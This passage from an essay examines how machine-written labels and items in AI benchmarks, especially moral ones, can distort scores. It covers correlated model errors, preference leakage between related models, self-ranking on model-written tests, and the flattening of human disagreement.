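| A model unrelated to the labelling model | 85% | 15 of 100 | 78% |
| A model related to the labelling model | 80% | 60 of 100 | 82% |
| The labelling model itself | 90% | 100 of 100 | 100% |

The related model scores higher than the unrelated one although it agrees with people less often, and the labelling model scores higher than a model that makes no errors. Only a large lead in agreement with people guarantees a higher score. If the reference is wrong on 10% of items, a model that agrees with people more than 20 points more often than another can't score below it, however the errors overlap.

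This arithmetic applies to any reference labels, whether people or machines produced them. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that correcting errors in existing test labels raised language models' scores and changed their ranking. Machine labels need extra caution because their errors are more likely to resemble those of the models under test.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

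Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from tasks unrelated to morality. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same developer chose the same wrong answer more often, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

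The researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key. Scoring this way overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than that one, especially those from the same developer, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger models.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied language models used as judges. Among ten judges, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A correlation of that size would raise the 74% in the worked example to 79%. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only if the analysis ignored shared errors.

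There is also direct evidence from a moral task in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), for which three people relabelled each of 500 items from ETHICS. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each agreed with the human majority on 88% to 89% of items. If their errors were independent, any two of them would agree about 80% of the time, but they agreed 91.2% of the time. By the arithmetic above, when one of these models disagreed with the human majority, a second model did too in about six cases out of ten.

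If someone had used one of the three models as a hidden reference, the other two would have scored about 91%. That is only slightly above their real agreement with people, so the scores themselves would not have been very misleading. But a model that agreed with people equally often and made independent errors would have scored about 80%, and would have looked much worse than the other two.

Some of these shared errors may be the annotators' mistakes. Each item had only three annotators. A different three would sometimes have produced the opposite majority, and the models may have been closer to what most people think. The same ambiguity affects the Russian texts where neither annotator chose the reference label.

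### When a model writes the items

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, isolated the effect of machine-written items by using human answers. They started with two reading tests written by crowd workers. CondaQA tests whether readers can work out what follows from a negated statement, and DROP tests counting or arithmetic based on a passage. GPT-4-Turbo wrote new questions and made small edits to passages or questions that change what the reader has to work out.

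One researcher discarded invalid items. Three people then answered each remaining question, and the team kept the questions on which at least two of them agreed. In a separate comparison, 16 language-technology researchers often preferred the generated material to the original because it followed the guidelines more closely.

Five models were then tested on both versions. The CondaQA figures below are percentages of correct answers, and the DROP figures measure word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

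| Tested model | CondaQA, written by people | CondaQA, written by GPT-4-Turbo | DROP, written by people | DROP, written by GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The machine-written questions were easier for every model, raising scores by about 21 points on average for DROP and 7 for CondaQA. The order of the models stayed the same on DROP, but on CondaQA GPT-4o went from last place to first. The published percentages imply fewer than 120 human-written CondaQA questions, so chance could explain some of the change in order. GPT-4-Turbo gained only 3 points on the CondaQA questions it had written, so the results don't suggest that writing the questions gave it an advantage.

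These are reading tests, and the result carries over most naturally to moral tests with a right answer, such as the clear-cut half of MoralChoice. Models may score well there partly because GPT-4 wrote easy scenarios, even though people checked every one.

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of items from that of labels. Seven models each generated tests of mathematics and language understanding, and on average they did better on their own tests than their results on human-made ones would predict. The researchers attributed 67% of this advantage in mathematics, and 80% in language understanding, to wrong labels that the model repeated when it took the test. They attributed the rest to the model's choice of topics and its wording. The split is approximate, partly because another model, o3-mini, stood in for human annotators in one step. Still, it suggests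 that knowing who labelled the questions is more useful to a reader than knowing who wrote them.

The advantage can be large enough to decide a ranking. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts for a translation test, scored the translations and ranked itself first. The source languages included Bemba and Aymara, in which the models write repetitive, recognisable text. The researchers expect the effect to be much weaker in widely used languages, so it may hardly apply to moral scenarios in English.

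In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options, a compromise and a new way of framing the problem, to each of 307 two-choice moral dilemmas. People wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143. Five people and 15 language models judged each dilemma.

| Who chose | Chose an added option written by people | Chose an added option written by GPT-5 |
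|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| 15 language models, on average | 41.0% | 82.0% |

Weighted by the number of dilemmas, these figures average about 61% for people and 60% for the models. A reader who saw only these averages would miss that the models chose the added options much less often than people did when humans had written them, and much more often when GPT-5 had. The open models showed nearly as large a difference as GPT-5 did, so this isn't just a model favouring its own work.

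Choi and colleagues report the split and rightly warn against reading it as cause and effect, because the two groups of options belonged to different dilemmas. GPT-5's options may also have been better, although the human participants didn't choose them noticeably more often.

### Preference leakage between related models

Machine origin can also distort a result when one model supplies the training data and a related model judges the outcome. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this *preference leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and trained a separate copy of a small student model on each set of answers. The students then answered general chatbot questions from two standard tests, and the three large models judged which student's answers were better.

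The preference leakage score compares how often a student model wins when its own teacher is the judge with its average win rate under both teachers. For students based on Mistral-7B, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6%. At that score, a student that won half its comparisons on average would win about 62% when judged by its own teacher and 38% when judged by the other. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero. Those two may not favor their own students, or they may rate the same answers highly, in which case the score wouldn't detect the bias.

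The researchers varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relation between the two | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| One trained on the other's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Replacing the judge with a newer or larger model from the same company therefore reduces the bias but may not remove it. The judges could not reliably tell which answers came from their own students, so asking a judge whether it recognises the text would be a poor safeguard. Much of the bias seems to come from style and layout. In a follow-up with a newer Gemini judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

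This experiment didn't test moral judgment either. Leakage was smallest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and larger for subjective ones, such as writing. That is some reason to expect leakage in moral advice, where much depends on the judge's taste, but the 23.6% figure is not an estimate for a moral benchmark.

A classifier trained on a model's labels can learn that model's mistakes, even though bare labels carry none of its writing style. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, trained a small classifier to detect political stances. It reached 83.6% accuracy with trusted labels and 71.5% with labels from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both Qwen and the classifier did worst on the rarer categories. If the researchers had also tested the classifier against Qwen's labels, many of those mistakes would have counted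 as correct. A moral classifier trained and tested on labels from one model could neglect uncommon values in the same way and still get a good score.

### What happens to human disagreement

So far the standard for judging models has been the majority view, but on many moral questions a large minority disagrees. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models divide over 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Commenters gave 51,776 judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma. The researchers queried each of ten models as many times as there were human judgments on a dilemma, then compared the shares of human and model judgments that called the behavior acceptable.

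The shares differed by about 25 percentage points for the GPT models and 28 for Claude. The difference was slightly smaller, at 22 points, for a panel that combined all ten models. The models came close to people when nearly all the commenters agreed. In the most divided dilemmas, the difference rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel, because the models often kept giving one answer, usually "acceptable". If 55% of people answer "acceptable" and a model gives that answer every time, the difference is 45 points, even though the model's answer matches the majority's.

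A machine label can therefore match the most common human answer and still hide how much people disagree. Asking the model again doesn't help much, since repeated answers may make a divisive case look settled. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern for the Moral Machine, a large study of whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models matched people's overall preferences but expressed them with near certainty, while people's answers were more graded.

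The models' reasons were also less varied. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the values in the models' explanations, compared with 35.2% in the commenters'.

Russo and colleagues disclose that they used GPT-4o-mini to rewrite every dilemma to make it less recognisable. The commenters had judged the original dilemmas, and their judgments were reused as labels for the rewritten ones, so some of the measured difference may come from changes in the text.

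The values came from Kaleido, which was trained on GPT-4's labels in ValuePrism. Using it on both sets of explanations makes the comparison fairer, but it may detect "autonomy" more easily in a model's tidy sentence than in a Reddit comment. That could explain part of the difference between 81.6% and 35.2%, though probably not all of it. Having people judge a sample of the retellings and sort a sample of the explanations by hand would show how much these steps matter.

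### When the origin matters little

Researchers can avoid relying on inherited labels by collecting new human ones, as Machidon and colleagues did for ETHICS. Shafiei and colleagues did the same for dilemmas from DailyDilemmas, which GPT-4 had written, and compared models separately with people's choices before and after reading the consequences. The models agreed with the choices people made before reading the consequences in 62% to 88% of dilemmas. Those figures measure agreement with people, whatever labels DailyDilemmas originally contained. The writer of the items can still affect how hard they are, as the reading tests showed.

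Label origin is also irrelevant when a study compares what different models choose and treats no choice as correct, for example by measuring how often two models pick the same action in MoralChoice. It does matter if the study uses machine-made lists of values to turn the choices into scores for honesty or care, as DailyDilemmas does. The origin of the options can matter too. Models responded very differently to the options GPT-5 added than to the human-written ones, even though those dilemmas had no right answer.

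Claims about consistency are the least affected by a hidden machine origin. Farid and colleagues measured how often a model changes its verdict when the same scenario appears in another language. The calculation compares two answers from one model, so a wrong reference label wouldn't affect it. Similarly, Shafiei and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same action in 84 of 100 dilemmas with and without a description of the consequences. Such figures measure how stable a model's judgments are, not whether they are right, since a model that called everything acceptable would be perfectly consistent.

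Labels whose machine origin is hidden may affect only some of a paper's results. For example, if a paper reports that a model is 80% accurate and changes its answer in 15% of translations, such labels cast doubt on the first figure but not the second.

### Whether strong models already match average judgment

One objection is that a hidden machine origin no longer matters, because good models now predict average human judgment so well that their labels are as good as people's. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) provides serious evidence for this. It used ratings from 555 people in the United States, who judged how appropriate a behavior is in a given place, such as laughing at a job interview, on a scale from 0 to 9. There were also 555 combinations of behavior and place, with about 40 ratings each.

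The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to predict the average rating. Its predictions were off by 0.68 points on average, a smaller error than that of any of the 555 participants' own ratings. Even with its predictions rounded to whole numbers, as the participants' ratings were, it was more accurate than 553 of the participants. With the same rounding, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 were more accurate than between 96% and 99% of participants.

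If a researcher wants to know the average view and can afford only one annotator per item, a good model's prediction may well be a better label than that annotator's rating. The UltraFeedback test, in which GPT-4 agreed with students about as often as the students agreed with one another, supports the same conclusion. The comparison by Strimling and colleagues favoured the model somewhat, since the model had to predict the average while each participant gave a personal rating. Strimling and colleagues argue that it is still fair because a rating of appropriateness is largely a report of what one's society thinks.

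The result applies to a model asked to predict what Americans think, and most machine labels aren't produced that way. The prompts behind ValuePrism and CMoralEval, for example, didn't ask for a prediction of average opinion, and a model that can predict average opinion may not do so when asked for something else.

The models' remaining errors were also correlated with one another, at between 0.29 and 0.60 across the 555 combinations. People gave kissing at the movies a middling 4.57, and all four models rated it at least 1.5 points too high. All four rated mumbling at the movies at least 2 points too low, perhaps because "mumble" sounds rude, although it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. A test built on one model's ratings would reward the others for both mistakes. High average accuracy makes such items rarer, but they can still decide a close ranking.

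How closely a model matches people also depends on the measure. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), models predicted whether people would report someone's wrongdoing. The rank correlation between their predictions and human answers was above 0.90, so the models ranked situations fairly well by how likely people were to report. Yet their predictions were off by 22.7 percentage points on average. Reporting only the correlation would make the models seem much closer to people than they were.

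An average also can't show whether the public is divided. A mean rating of 4.5 could come from people who all feel lukewarm or from two camps at opposite ends of the scale. Strimling and colleagues tested the models on everyday manners in one country and caution that the models might do worse for culturally distant societies. Moral dilemmas are harder because more of them also divide people within a country.

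Finally, two judges can give an action the same label for different reasons. For the everyday moral items in their study, Machidon and colleagues had people and models pick the principles that made an action wrong, such as harm or broken promises. They measured the overlap between two judges as the number of principles both picked divided by the number either picked. Two people overlapped by 0.42 on average, and a person and a model by somewhat less, 0.35. The three leading models overlapped with each other by 0.69. Collecting explanations from several models would therefore give a much narrower range of moral views than collecting them from the same number of people.
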